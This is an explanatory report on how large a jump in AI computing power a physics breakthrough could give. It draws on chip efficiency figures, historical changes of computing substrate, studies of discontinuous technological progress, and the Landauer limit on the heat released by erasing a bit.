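# Could a physics breakthrough give artificial intelligence a large jump in computing power, and how large could it be?

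## What counts as a jump in computing power

Each step of a calculation is a physical event, such as charge moving through a transistor, light passing through a lens, or a current circulating in a superconductor. The physical system that carries out a computation is called its substrate. Almost all computing today uses silicon transistors, and the AI systems of the 2020s need enormous numbers of them. The laws of physics limit how fast any substrate can work and how little energy each step can use, and silicon is still far from some of those limits. A new physical effect, or a new way to use known physics, could therefore give AI developers far more computing power than they now expect. The candidates range from better use of ordinary chips to machines that would work only if nature followed laws nobody has observed.

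The idea comes up in discussions of superintelligence, meaning an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) covers several routes to it: AI, whole-brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks of people. An online reading group discussed the book that year, and in the session titled *SRG 4* the organiser asked whether Bostrom had missed any plausible route. One participant answered that unexpected advances in physics might raise computing power super-exponentially, as people had once hoped quantum computers would, and that brute-force algorithms or a simulated ecosystem could then reach superintelligence. The same list included a cloned Neanderthal and reading the whole LessWrong website in one sitting, so the suggestion was not a serious forecast. It is still a reasonable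 place to start, because it conflates two questions: how much cheaper computation might become, and which computations would benefit.

### Operations, joules and effective compute

The usual unit of work in AI is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. Chip makers write this rate as FLOPS and add prefixes, so a petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second, an exaFLOPS is 10^18 and a zettaFLOPS is 10^21. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six orders of magnitude are a factor of a million. Energy efficiency is the number of operations a machine performs per joule. Since a watt is one joule per second, dividing a chip's FLOP/s by its power in watts gives its FLOP per joule.

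AI uses these operations for training and inference. In training, a language model processes trillions of words and word fragments and learns to estimate what comes next; the largest runs use up to 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations in parallel) and tens to hundreds of megawatts (Perkowitz, *The physics of novel computation*, 2026). In inference, the finished model answers users. Inference needs less power at any moment, but it runs continuously and the answers have to come quickly. Most of the arithmetic in both is multiplying large tables of numbers, so a substrate that did only this well could still matter a great deal.

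Better software can substitute for better hardware. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines the two in a measure called effective training compute, which is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without new algorithms. For example, a developer who doubles the number of operations and also finds a method that needs a third as many raises effective compute sixfold. The paper estimates that effective compute from pretraining, the main phase of training, grows more than tenfold a year, or more than thirtyfold with the improvements developers make after pretraining. A physics breakthrough would raise only the hardware part of effective compute, at least at first.

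### Cheaper steps, fewer steps and unsolvable problems

A constant-factor gain makes every operation cheaper or faster by the same factor, whatever the problem. If new hardware ran everything 200 times as fast, a 30-day training run would take 3.6 hours and a 300-day run would take 36 hours. Better transistors could provide this kind of gain.

A scaling gain comes from needing fewer steps, and the saving grows with the size of the problem. To find one marked item in an unsorted list of N items, an ordinary computer may have to look at all N, while a quantum computer needs about the square root of N steps. For a million items, that is about a thousand steps instead of a million. For 10^12 items, it is about a million steps instead of 10^12, so the advantage grows from a thousandfold to a millionfold. But if each quantum step took a million times as long as an ordinary one, the two machines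 would take the same time at 10^12 items, and the quantum computer would be slower on every shorter list. A scaling gain can therefore be expressed as a single figure, such as "a thousand times faster", only for a stated problem size.

Researchers who measure progress in AI software have run into the same difficulty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares two training methods by a function f(C), the compute-equivalent gain. The newer method needs only C/f(C) operations to match what the older one achieves with C, so if f(C) is 10, it needs a tenth as many. But if f changes with C, a method can appear to improve from year to year only because people use it in larger training runs.

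Ordinary computers cannot solve some problems, however many steps they take. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary computer can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. A related example is the busy beaver problem, which is to find the longest run, among those that eventually stop, of an idealised computer with a given number of internal states and a tape of zeros and ones that starts out blank. The longest run is 6 steps with two states, 21 with three, 107 with four and 47,176,870 with five. No program can work out this number for every count of states, however fast the hardware. A device that could do so would be a jump in computing power that can't be measured as a multiple of existing speed.

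The difference between these gains is clearest with brute force, the method in the reading-group comment. Suppose a solution is a string of yes-or-no choices that can be found only by trying every combination. A machine that checks 10^22 combinations a second can exhaust about 98 choices in a year, and one a million times as fast can exhaust about 118. The millionfold speed-up adds only about twenty choices because each further choice doubles the work. The simulated ecosystem is a better candidate for a constant-factor gain. Evolving intelligence inside a computer might take an enormous number of operations, but if that number is fixed, a large enough speed-up would make it feasible.

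### The gigawatt comparison

The simplest common yardstick for comparing computing substrates is the number of operations per second that each would deliver on one gigawatt. Figures for single devices are hard to compare because substrates differ in size, price and operating temperature, but all of them need power. Speed alone is not enough, because a switch that flips a thousand times as fast but uses a thousand times the energy per flip would do only a thousandth as many operations on the same power. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The largest AI data centres draw close to that much, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI.

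Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note from an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the present efficiency of silicon chips at about 10^13 FLOP per joule. A gigawatt is 10^9 joules per second, so it can power about 10^22 FLOP/s.

Forethought's efficiency figure holds only when the chip works with very short numbers. Precision is how many bits a chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and less traffic to and from memory, but they are rounded more. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, rates its Blackwell Ultra GPU at 15 petaFLOPS with 4-bit numbers, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists the chip's power as 1,400 watts. That is 1.07 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, almost exactly Forethought's figure. But a data centre also has to power its other processors,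 memory, network and cooling. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that GPUs use only about 40% of the total power. At that share, a one-gigawatt data centre of Blackwell Ultras would perform roughly 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

The next generation, Rubin, makes up the difference. NVIDIA publishes figures for a complete 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, and multiplying them by ten gives the gigawatt values:

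| Precision | Operations per second on one gigawatt | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1.4 × 10^22 | 1.4 × 10^13 |
| 8-bit | 7 × 10^21 | 7 × 10^12 |
| 16-bit | 1.6 × 10^21 | 1.6 × 10^12 |

10^22 FLOP/s is a reasonable round estimate for new hardware at 4-bit precision, but about six times too high at 16-bit precision. These figures are based on the manufacturer's peak rates, which real workloads don't reach. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 10^22 FLOP/s, that run would take about fourteen hours.

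Lowering numerical precision can also produce jumps in computing power that owe little to physics. If a firm halves the number of bits in each number and doubles its operations per second, the gain is real if its models still work, but it doesn't come from a new substrate. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) therefore uses separate terms for the silicon itself, lower precision and model architecture, and warns that real efficiency gains are otherwise hard to distinguish from changes in bookkeeping. Any claim for a new substrate should compare it with silicon at the same precision.

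Operations per second also leave out memory and the links between chips. NVIDIA advertises up to ten times as many tokens (word fragments) per megawatt from Rubin racks as from the earlier Blackwell racks, although the 4-bit training speed of each GPU rose only from 10 to 35 petaFLOPS. Most of the claimed gain beyond that must come from other parts of the system. Epoch AI's *AI chips* similarly reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The gigawatt comparison therefore measures only arithmetic, and a substrate that did well on it could still perform poorly if data reached it too slowly.

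### How many years ahead of the trend

Computing power for AI already grows quickly, so the size of a jump depends partly on when ordinary growth would have reached the same level. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a study of sudden advances in the history of technology, measures a discontinuity by how many years early the progress came, and classes 10 to 100 years as moderate. The number of years is the logarithm of the factor by which computing power jumps, divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

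Forethought cites an estimate that chips of the present type could still improve about 200-fold. It puts the total improvement possible before reaching the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing a bit must release, at somewhat more than a millionfold. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval four- to sixfold), according to Epoch AI figures updated in November 2026. At that rate, a 200-fold jump equals 3.3 years of growth, and a millionfold jump equals 8.6 years.

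Chips improve far more slowly than training runs grow. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that energy efficiency doubles every two years, and the institute's current overview still gives roughly 40% a year. At that rate, chips would take nearly sixteen years to match the 200-fold jump and about forty-one to match the millionfold jump.

| What grows | Factor per year | 200-fold jump | Millionfold jump |
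|---|---|---|---|
| Effective training compute (pretraining) | 10 | 2.3 years | 6 years |
| Frontier training compute | 5 | 3.3 years | 8.6 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 | 5.8 years | 15 years |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 13 years | 35 years |
| Chip energy efficiency | 1.4 | 16 years | 41 years |

On AI Impacts' scale, a 200-fold gain in efficiency would be a moderate discontinuity in the history of chips, but even a millionfold gain would fall just short of one in the history of training runs. The trend in chip efficiency is the right comparison for judging how surprising a discovery is as physics, and the trend in training compute is the right one for judging how much it would advance AI. AI Impacts concedes in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that choosing how to extrapolate takes judgement.

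The fivefold trend also makes ordinary growth look easier to sustain than it is, because much of it came from higher spending. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run would cost about sixty times as much after 3.3 years, the time the trend takes to produce a 200-fold increase in computing power. After 8.6 years, the time it takes to produce a millionfold increase, a run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $47 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. Nobody could spend that much, so "nine years of growth" understates what a millionfold jump would supply. Developers would reach another limit sooner. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the world's stock of AI computing, which they can do only until they hold a large share of it. After that, their growth would depend on total chip production,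 and the 2.5-fold row of the table would be the better guide.

### The quantities that set the limits

Several features of physics limit how large each jump could be. Erasing information releases a minimum amount of heat, called the Landauer limit, which falls in proportion to the machine's temperature, though refrigeration also takes energy. Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects, links speed to energy, because a system with little energy cannot change quickly from one distinct state to another. The speed of light limits the size of fast machines. Light travels 6 centimetres in one tick of a 5-gigahertz processor, so parts further apart than that cannot exchange results within a tick. Gravity limits density, because enough energy in a small enough space collapses into a black hole.

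Temperature, Planck's constant, light speed and gravity constrain how much energy computing steps use, how fast they run and how densely they can be packed, whereas the linearity of quantum mechanics constrains how many steps a hard problem needs. Linearity means that when a system is in a combination of states, each part evolves as it would have done alone, and the results add up. A quantum computer can hold a combination of all possible answers, but linearity prevents it from picking out the right one in a few steps unless the problem has some structure to exploit. Even a slight departure from linearity could reduce the number of steps by more than any constant factor, but no experiment has found one.

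## How large past changes of substrate were

Past changes of substrate in computing give some record of how large such a jump can be and how soon it makes computation cheaper. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. After mechanical calculators, the devices used relays (1939 to 1944), vacuum tubes (1942 to 1961), separate transistors (1956 to 1979) and, from 1971, microprocessors. A microprocessor packs many transistors onto one chip, so it changed how transistors were made but not the substrate. That leaves two changes to examine, from relays to tubes and from tubes to transistors.

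### From relays to vacuum tubes

A relay is a switch in which an electromagnet moves a metal contact. In a vacuum tube, a small voltage controls a stream of electrons and nothing solid has to move. ENIAC, the electronic computer that the US War Department announced in February 1946, calculated with tubes. Tube computers were about a thousand times faster than relay machines because electrons can change course much faster than pieces of metal, according to *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011).

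ENIAC was exceptional, and the rise is smaller in Nordhaus's figures for the median machine of each period. His index's unit of computing power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds.

| Period | Computing power (by hand = 1) | Cost per million units (2006 dollars) | Cycles per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–39 | 17.8 | $91.60 | 0.75 |
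| 1940–49 | 1,670 | $25.70 | 25,000 |
| 1950–59 | 118,000 | $0.76 (corrected; see below) | 180,000 |
| 1960–69 | 2,920,000 | $0.034 | 1,000,000 |
| 1970–79 | 74,800,000 | $0.0006 | 5,560,000 |

Median computing power rose 94-fold between 1900–39 and the 1940s. Nordhaus's growth rates imply that this rise took about 24 years. At the pre-war growth rate of about 2.4% a year, it would have taken about 190 years.

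The number of cycles per second rose far more, by a factor of about 33,000. The difference arises partly because a computer also has to store numbers and move them in and out. For most machines between the Second World War and about 1975, Nordhaus used an index devised by Kenneth Knight of RAND, which multiplies a term for word length by memory size and divides the result by the sum of calculation time and input-output time. When input and output take up most of that time, faster arithmetic raises the index only slightly.

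The growth rate changed as well as the level. Before 1945 the cost of a computation barely fell from one decade to the next. Over the following ten years it halved about every eighteen months, and even in the slowest later decade, 1975 to 1985, it halved about every three years. Nordhaus tested for the date of the break and found that 1944 fits best, though he couldn't clearly rule out the years on either side.

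The size of this jump is uncertain. Nordhaus found performance data for 32 technologies from before 1940 but considers only twelve reasonably reliable, and estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. An error that large would still leave a rise of about 30-fold. The cause is harder to establish. Tubes arrived during a war in which governments paid heavily for calculation, and John von Neumann set out the principles of modern computer architecture in 1945, so the new substrate wasn't the only cause of the faster growth that followed.

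### Speed rose before costs fell

In the 1940s, the median cost of a computation fell only 3.6-fold while computing power rose 94-fold. A typical machine therefore cost roughly 26 times as much per second to run. The new machines could finish calculations that nobody could have finished before, but they did not yet make ordinary calculation much cheaper.

The cost of computing fell sharply about a decade after the jump in speed. It dropped 34-fold between the 1940s and the 1950s and another 23-fold by the 1960s. These figures depend on correcting Nordhaus's printed table, which gives the cost for the 1950s as $76.40, three times the figure for the 1940s, and so makes the delay look like two decades. The $76.40 must be a misprint for $0.764. The same row gives the cost in labour as 0.0709 hours, so $76.40 would imply a wage of more than $1,000 an hour, against about $8 in the 1940s row. His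 separate table of growth rates also fits only the lower figure.

With a lag like this, an AI developer who had one extremely fast and expensive machine could finish a single training run sooner, but could not serve many more users or run many more experiments on the same budget.

### From vacuum tubes to transistors

Researchers at Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in 1947. Manufacturers began to put it into computers between 1953 and 1956, and transistor machines reached the market in large numbers from 1959 to 1961. The first computers therefore came six to nine years after the discovery, and wide use came twelve to fourteen years after it. (Whether a discovery today would take as long depends on how chip factories and their suppliers work, a question for a later section.)

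The transistor's clearest immediate advantage was in energy. Among computers released from 1959 to 1961, Koomey and colleagues found about a hundredfold difference between the most and the least electricity-intensive. In the years after 2000 for which they have several machines, the spread within a year was only a factor of two or three, so most of the gap around 1960 probably came from the switch from tubes to transistors. But that gap is between the worst machines and the best, so a hundredfold is a generous estimate of what a buyer gained by replacing a good tube computer with a good transistor one.

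Even a hundredfold gain from the change to transistors would not have been far ahead of the trend. Tube computers had been improving quickly, as engineers made the tubes smaller and ran them on lower currents. From 1946 to 1958, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.35 years. That is a gain of about 470-fold over the twelve years, larger than the gain from changing to transistors. At that rate, a hundredfold gain equals nine years of progress, just short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity.

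Nordhaus's cost figures show no break in the trend when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, either. The cost of computation halved about every 1.5 years from 1945 to 1955 and every 1.6 years from 1955 to 1965. Koomey and colleagues found that progress in energy efficiency even slowed while computers were still built from individually wired transistors.

The transistor mattered more for the improvements it later allowed than for its initial gain. Engineers kept shrinking it for half a century, which made it faster and cheaper and reduced its power use. Between 1946 and 2009, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years on average, a gain of about a trillionfold. At most a hundredfold of that came from the change from tubes to transistors itself. Tubes probably could not have kept up the same pace, since their heat already made large machines unreliable. A new substrate can therefore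 be extremely important without producing a jump when it first appears, and a forecast based on its early devices would miss most of its value.

### The search for sudden progress in other technologies

Two changes of substrate are a small sample. AI Impacts studied a wider range of technologies to learn how often progress jumps. Its researchers began with around ninety suggestions of possibly abrupt change, according to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. They prepared 21 case studies and found data for 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest structure or the speed of a message across the Atlantic.

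The researchers compared each new data point with an extension of the earlier trend. Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year, then went from 600 to 800 units in five years. At the earlier rate that gain would have taken a hundred years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They called a discontinuity large if it exceeded a hundred years, and robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation. Ten events were both large and robust.

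| Event | Year | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
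| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Only the nuclear weapon and the superconductor depended on newly discovered physics. In several other cases, somebody decided to build something very large, or a technology that had been improving for years became good enough to compete on a new measure. Katja Grace, who led the project, attributes the jump in transatlantic speed to the second cause. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed did not count towards the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Grace (2020)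 notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. By 1919, aeroplanes were four times as fast as the fastest liner. A computing substrate could produce an apparent jump in the same way if it improved for years on laboratory problems and then became able to run ordinary AI programs.

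None of the 38 trends measures computing hardware. AI Impacts covers hardware separately in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), which finds that the number of instructions per second that a dollar buys has grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s. It describes earlier growth as small and ambiguous. One dataset suggests a tenfold gain every twenty years, while Nordhaus's earlier work found a slight decline.

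Jumps often come with a lasting change in the speed of progress, like the one in the 1940s. By Grace's quick count, 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She warns that the pattern needs checking. If it holds, a jump in computing power would be a reason to expect faster growth afterwards, and treating the jump as a one-time gain would underestimate its effect.

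### Why the first nuclear weapons were so powerful

Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives improved from about half as strong as TNT per kilogram to about twice as strong. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT per kilogram.

Fission releases far more energy than a chemical explosion because it splits the nucleus, where the strong nuclear force acts. Chemical explosives rearrange the electrons that bind atoms together, which involves the much weaker electromagnetic force. A molecule of TNT releases about 11 electronvolts when it explodes (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from one volt), while the fission of one uranium nucleus releases about 200 million. The molecule and the nucleus have nearly the same mass, so the ratio per kilogram is almost as large. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) lists 80.6 million megajoules per kilogram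 for uranium and 4.6 megajoules per kilogram for TNT, a ratio of about 17.5 million.

The first fission weapons released about 1/3,900 of the energy per kilogram that fission allows. Splitting one kilogram of material releases as much energy as 17.5 kilotons of TNT, so an explosion of about 20 kilotons requires splitting only a little over one kilogram, but the whole bomb weighed more than four tonnes. Engineers soon closed much of this gap. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that by 1960 the best weapons released 5 million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, although by then they also used fusion, which releases even more energy per kilogram than fission.

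A large gap in the underlying physics does not guarantee a jump. Cars with jet engines could in principle go much faster than cars with pistons, yet the first jet cars to take the record were only slightly faster, and the large gains came later. Grace argues that nuclear weapons could not have started out weak in the same way, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. A commenter on her essay objected that very weak nuclear weapons are possible, citing the American Davy Crockett, which had a yield of about 10 tons of TNT. The reply was that the Davy Crockett was also small, so its energy per kilogram was much closer to that of other nuclear weapons. The objection still weakens the argument, because a poor first weapon might have been easier to build. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the jump solely to the energy gap between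 nuclear and chemical explosives.

The transistor is closer to the jet car. The first transistors were not far better than vacuum tubes, and nothing required them to be. The forecaster Nuño Sempere points out that this happened again within the transistor era, when the MOSFET, the type that proved best for miniaturisation, was worse than its rival in its first years. We could infer much about the first machines from a candidate substrate's theoretical limit only if there were something like a critical mass, a reason why the substrate either works very well or not at all.

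### A superconductor above its supposed limit

A superconductor carries current without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The record for that temperature rose from about 4 kelvin in 1911 to less than 30 in the mid-1980s, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything much higher. In 1986, a ceramic reached 35 kelvin. The next year a related material, YBa2Cu3O7, reached 93. That 58-kelvin increase equaled about 140 years of progress at the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* also finds that the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, fourteen times as fast as before.

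The supposed limit came from a theory of how superconductivity worked in the materials then known, so it was much weaker than the speed of light or the Landauer limit, which do not depend on the material. This case gives some reason to doubt claims that a substrate cannot improve further when they rest on a single mechanism. It also shows that measuring a jump in years of earlier progress can mislead. The rise from 35 to 93 kelvin was only a factor of 2.7, but it counts as 140 years of progress because earlier progress had been so slow.

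### How far the count depends on the measure

The size of a jump can depend on the measure. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in energy per kilogram, but at first they were no cheaper than TNT for the same explosive energy. AI Impacts estimates that each extra bomb of the first type cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, or about $111,000 including the cost of the whole programme. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, though that price is for the explosive alone. The price advantage came later, as it did with electronic computers. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares the cost per death with that of firebombing and estimates that nuclear weapons were roughly competitive during the war and ten times cheaper by 1950.

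This may be because people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and so find many small ones, as AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests. Grace's later count fits this idea. Trends in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities, including less certain ones, while trends in how well a product did its main job averaged 0.3. Computations per dollar and per joule are close to what buyers of AI chips want, so jumps in them should be rarer than jumps in the speed of a single switch.

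The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. It was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend that British warships had followed, a curve that rises towards infinity in the late 1860s.

The choice of cases also inflates the count. AI Impacts found large, robust discontinuities in 32% of its trends, but it had picked trends that looked likely to contain them, and it treats the figure as a loose upper bound. Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a general list on Wikipedia. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24% of the sample, and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which gives 8%. He roughly estimates that about one technology in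 ten has a large, robust discontinuity at some point, at a rate of about 1% a year for those that ever have one.

Sempere's sample is fairer, but his judgements are looser. He relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and admits that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many. His list also mixes single products with whole fields, such as robotics, which have more chances to contain a jump. Still, he and AI Impacts used different methods and reached similar estimates of about a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a discontinuity in a given technology or trend.

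That rate does not apply to the efficiency of AI chips. The millionfold gain left before the Landauer limit equals only about 41 years of progress at today's pace, so ordinary chips could not produce a large discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale even if they reached that limit. A moderate discontinuity needs a gain of only 29 times, and the hundredfold gap between the computers of 1960 would equal nearly fourteen years of progress at today's pace.

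## Ordinary digital chips and the heat cost of erasing a bit

This report has so far given two estimates of how much silicon chips could still improve: about 200-fold for chips of the present type, and somewhat more than a millionfold before they reach the Landauer limit. The larger figure is roughly 15,000 times the smaller, although both describe digital machines that erase bits as they work. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how many bits an operation erases and how much heat each erasure releases.

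### Where a chip's energy goes

Nearly all processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) technology. In a CMOS transistor, the charge on an electrode determines whether current can flow through the channel beside it. The electrode acts as a capacitor, and charging a capacitance C to a voltage V draws energy CV² from the power supply. Half of that energy becomes heat in the circuit during charging, and the other half is stored until the electrode discharges, when it also becomes heat.

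*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) puts this energy at only 30 to 50 attojoules for a single transistor of current design (an attojoule is 10^-18 joules). At 0.7 volts, that means moving a few hundred electrons.

Charging the wires also takes energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), the source of the 200-fold estimate, gives the capacitance of on-chip wires as about 2 picofarads per centimetre. Sending a signal along one millimetre of wire at 0.7 volts therefore takes about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules), as much as switching two or three thousand transistors. Wire capacitance per centimetre barely changed between 2007 and 2022 while transistors shrank, so the wires' share of the energy grew. A 2004 study cited in the paper had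 already put that share at about half.

Transistors also leak a little current when they are off. If the 80 billion transistors in NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, leaked as much as some older designs, they would lose 520 of the chip's rated 700 watts even when idle. FinFETs, transistors whose electrode wraps around the channel, can reduce this loss to about a hundredth of a watt. Ho and colleagues therefore leave leakage out of their final model.

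Reading from memory uses much more energy than arithmetic. Lemieux and Overton (2026), in *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point*, list energy figures for chips of the 7-nanometre generation. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 210 femtojoules and adding them takes 110. Reading 64 bits takes 7,500 femtojoules from a small memory on the chip, and 350,000 from the stacked memory beside it. Since 64 bits hold four 16-bit numbers, fetching one number from the stacked memory takes about 270 times as much energy as a multiplication and an addition together. AI chips can spread this energy over many operations because multiplying large tables uses each number many times. If a chip uses a fetched number a thousand times, the fetch adds only about 27% to the energy used for the arithmetic.

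### The least heat for one bit

All these energy uses depend on engineering, but the Landauer limit, which Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, depends only on temperature. Its derivation starts with a memory cell equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1.

Entropy measures how many states a system might be in. For W equally likely states it is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The cell has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2. Resetting it to 0 leaves only one possible state, so its entropy falls to zero. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, so the heat must be at least kT ln 2. At 300 kelvin, kT is 4.14 × 10^-21 joules and the limit is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules. At that limit, one joule is enough for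 about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

The same reasoning applies to any step that loses information about its input. An AND gate, a small circuit that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, gives 0 for three pairs of inputs. If the inputs are random, two bits of information go in and only 0.81 come out, so a gate that discards its inputs loses 1.19 bits.

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, tested the limit with a silica bead two micrometres wide, suspended in water. A laser beam jumped 10,000 times a second between two points about a micrometre apart, creating two traps separated by an energy barrier. The bead represented 0 in the left trap and 1 in the right. To erase the bit, the researchers lowered the barrier from more than 8 kT to 2.2 kT, moved the cell of water so that drag pushed the bead into the left trap, and raised the barrier again. They calculated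 the heat from the bead's path and the drag force, and repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times.

Slower erasures released less heat. The results fitted a constant plus a term inversely proportional to the duration, and the constant was 0.72 kT, against a predicted 0.693 kT. The match is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because each measurement had an error of about 0.15 kT and the average included only trials in which the bead ended in the correct trap. Some single trials released less heat than the limit, which is possible because the limit applies to the average. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) confirmed the prediction with a different kind of trap.

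### How the 200-fold estimate works

Ho and colleagues divide the energy of an operation into two parts. The transistors' part is the energy per switch times the number of switches. The wires' part is the capacitance per metre times the length of each wire, the number of wires and the square of the voltage. For each quantity, they chose a range of values that an ideal chip might reach:

| Quantity | Today | Range for an ideal chip |
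|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 30–50 attojoules | 0.03–1 attojoule |
| Switches per operation | thousands | 30–3,000 (4-bit) |
| Wire capacitance per centimetre | 2 picofarads | 0.2–2 picofarads |
| Wire length per switch | about 240 nanometres | 12.5–190 nanometres |
| Voltage | about 0.7 volts | 0.1–0.6 volts |

They then drew values at random from these ranges many times. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule at 4-bit precision. They divided this by 16 to get 2.9 × 10^14 at 16-bit precision, assuming that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. The H100 achieves about 1.4 × 10^12, which leaves room for a 207-fold gain. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction. In a summary for Epoch AI, Ho and colleagues put the remaining possible gain at 50- to 1,000-fold.

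At the middle of each range, the transistors and the wires use about equal amounts of energy. (The paper's table makes the wires look worse, but its most favourable figure for them, 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP per joule, is a tenth of what its own inputs give.) Much of the possible saving in the wires depends on voltage. Cutting the voltage from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would reduce their energy use 49-fold, but cutting it to 0.5, which one source cited in the paper considers the practical minimum, would only halve it. Lowering the voltage is difficult because, at room temperature, the electrons' thermal energies are so spread out that changing a transistor's current tenfold takes at least 60 millivolts. The theoretical minimum supply is 36 millivolts, but at that voltage the "on" current would be only four times the "off" current.

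No one seems to have revised the estimate since, but newer chips allow a partial update. NVIDIA's figures for a complete Rubin site leave room for about a 180-fold improvement at 16-bit precision and 340-fold at 4-bit. The 4-bit figure is higher because moving from 16 bits to 4 makes Rubin only about nine times as fast, while the model assumes a sixteenfold saving.

The estimate is optimistic because it treats the short wires inside an arithmetic unit as typical of the whole chip, which leaves out most of the energy used to reach memory. It also assumes much smaller transistors than the industry expects soon. In the 2022 industry roadmap, the spacing between transistor gates falls only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. But the model excludes optical and analogue circuits, computation inside the memory itself and any scheme that avoids erasing bits, so the estimate is not a limit on silicon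 machines that use those methods.

### How many bits one operation erases

Forethought's larger figure starts from the Landauer limit itself, which allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. An operation on two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit number, so it loses 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, about 3 million times the present 10^13, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. The figure for today's chips is actually for 4-bit operations, while the limit is for 8-bit ones. Using Rubin's 8-bit rate instead raises the gain only slightly, to about 4 million.

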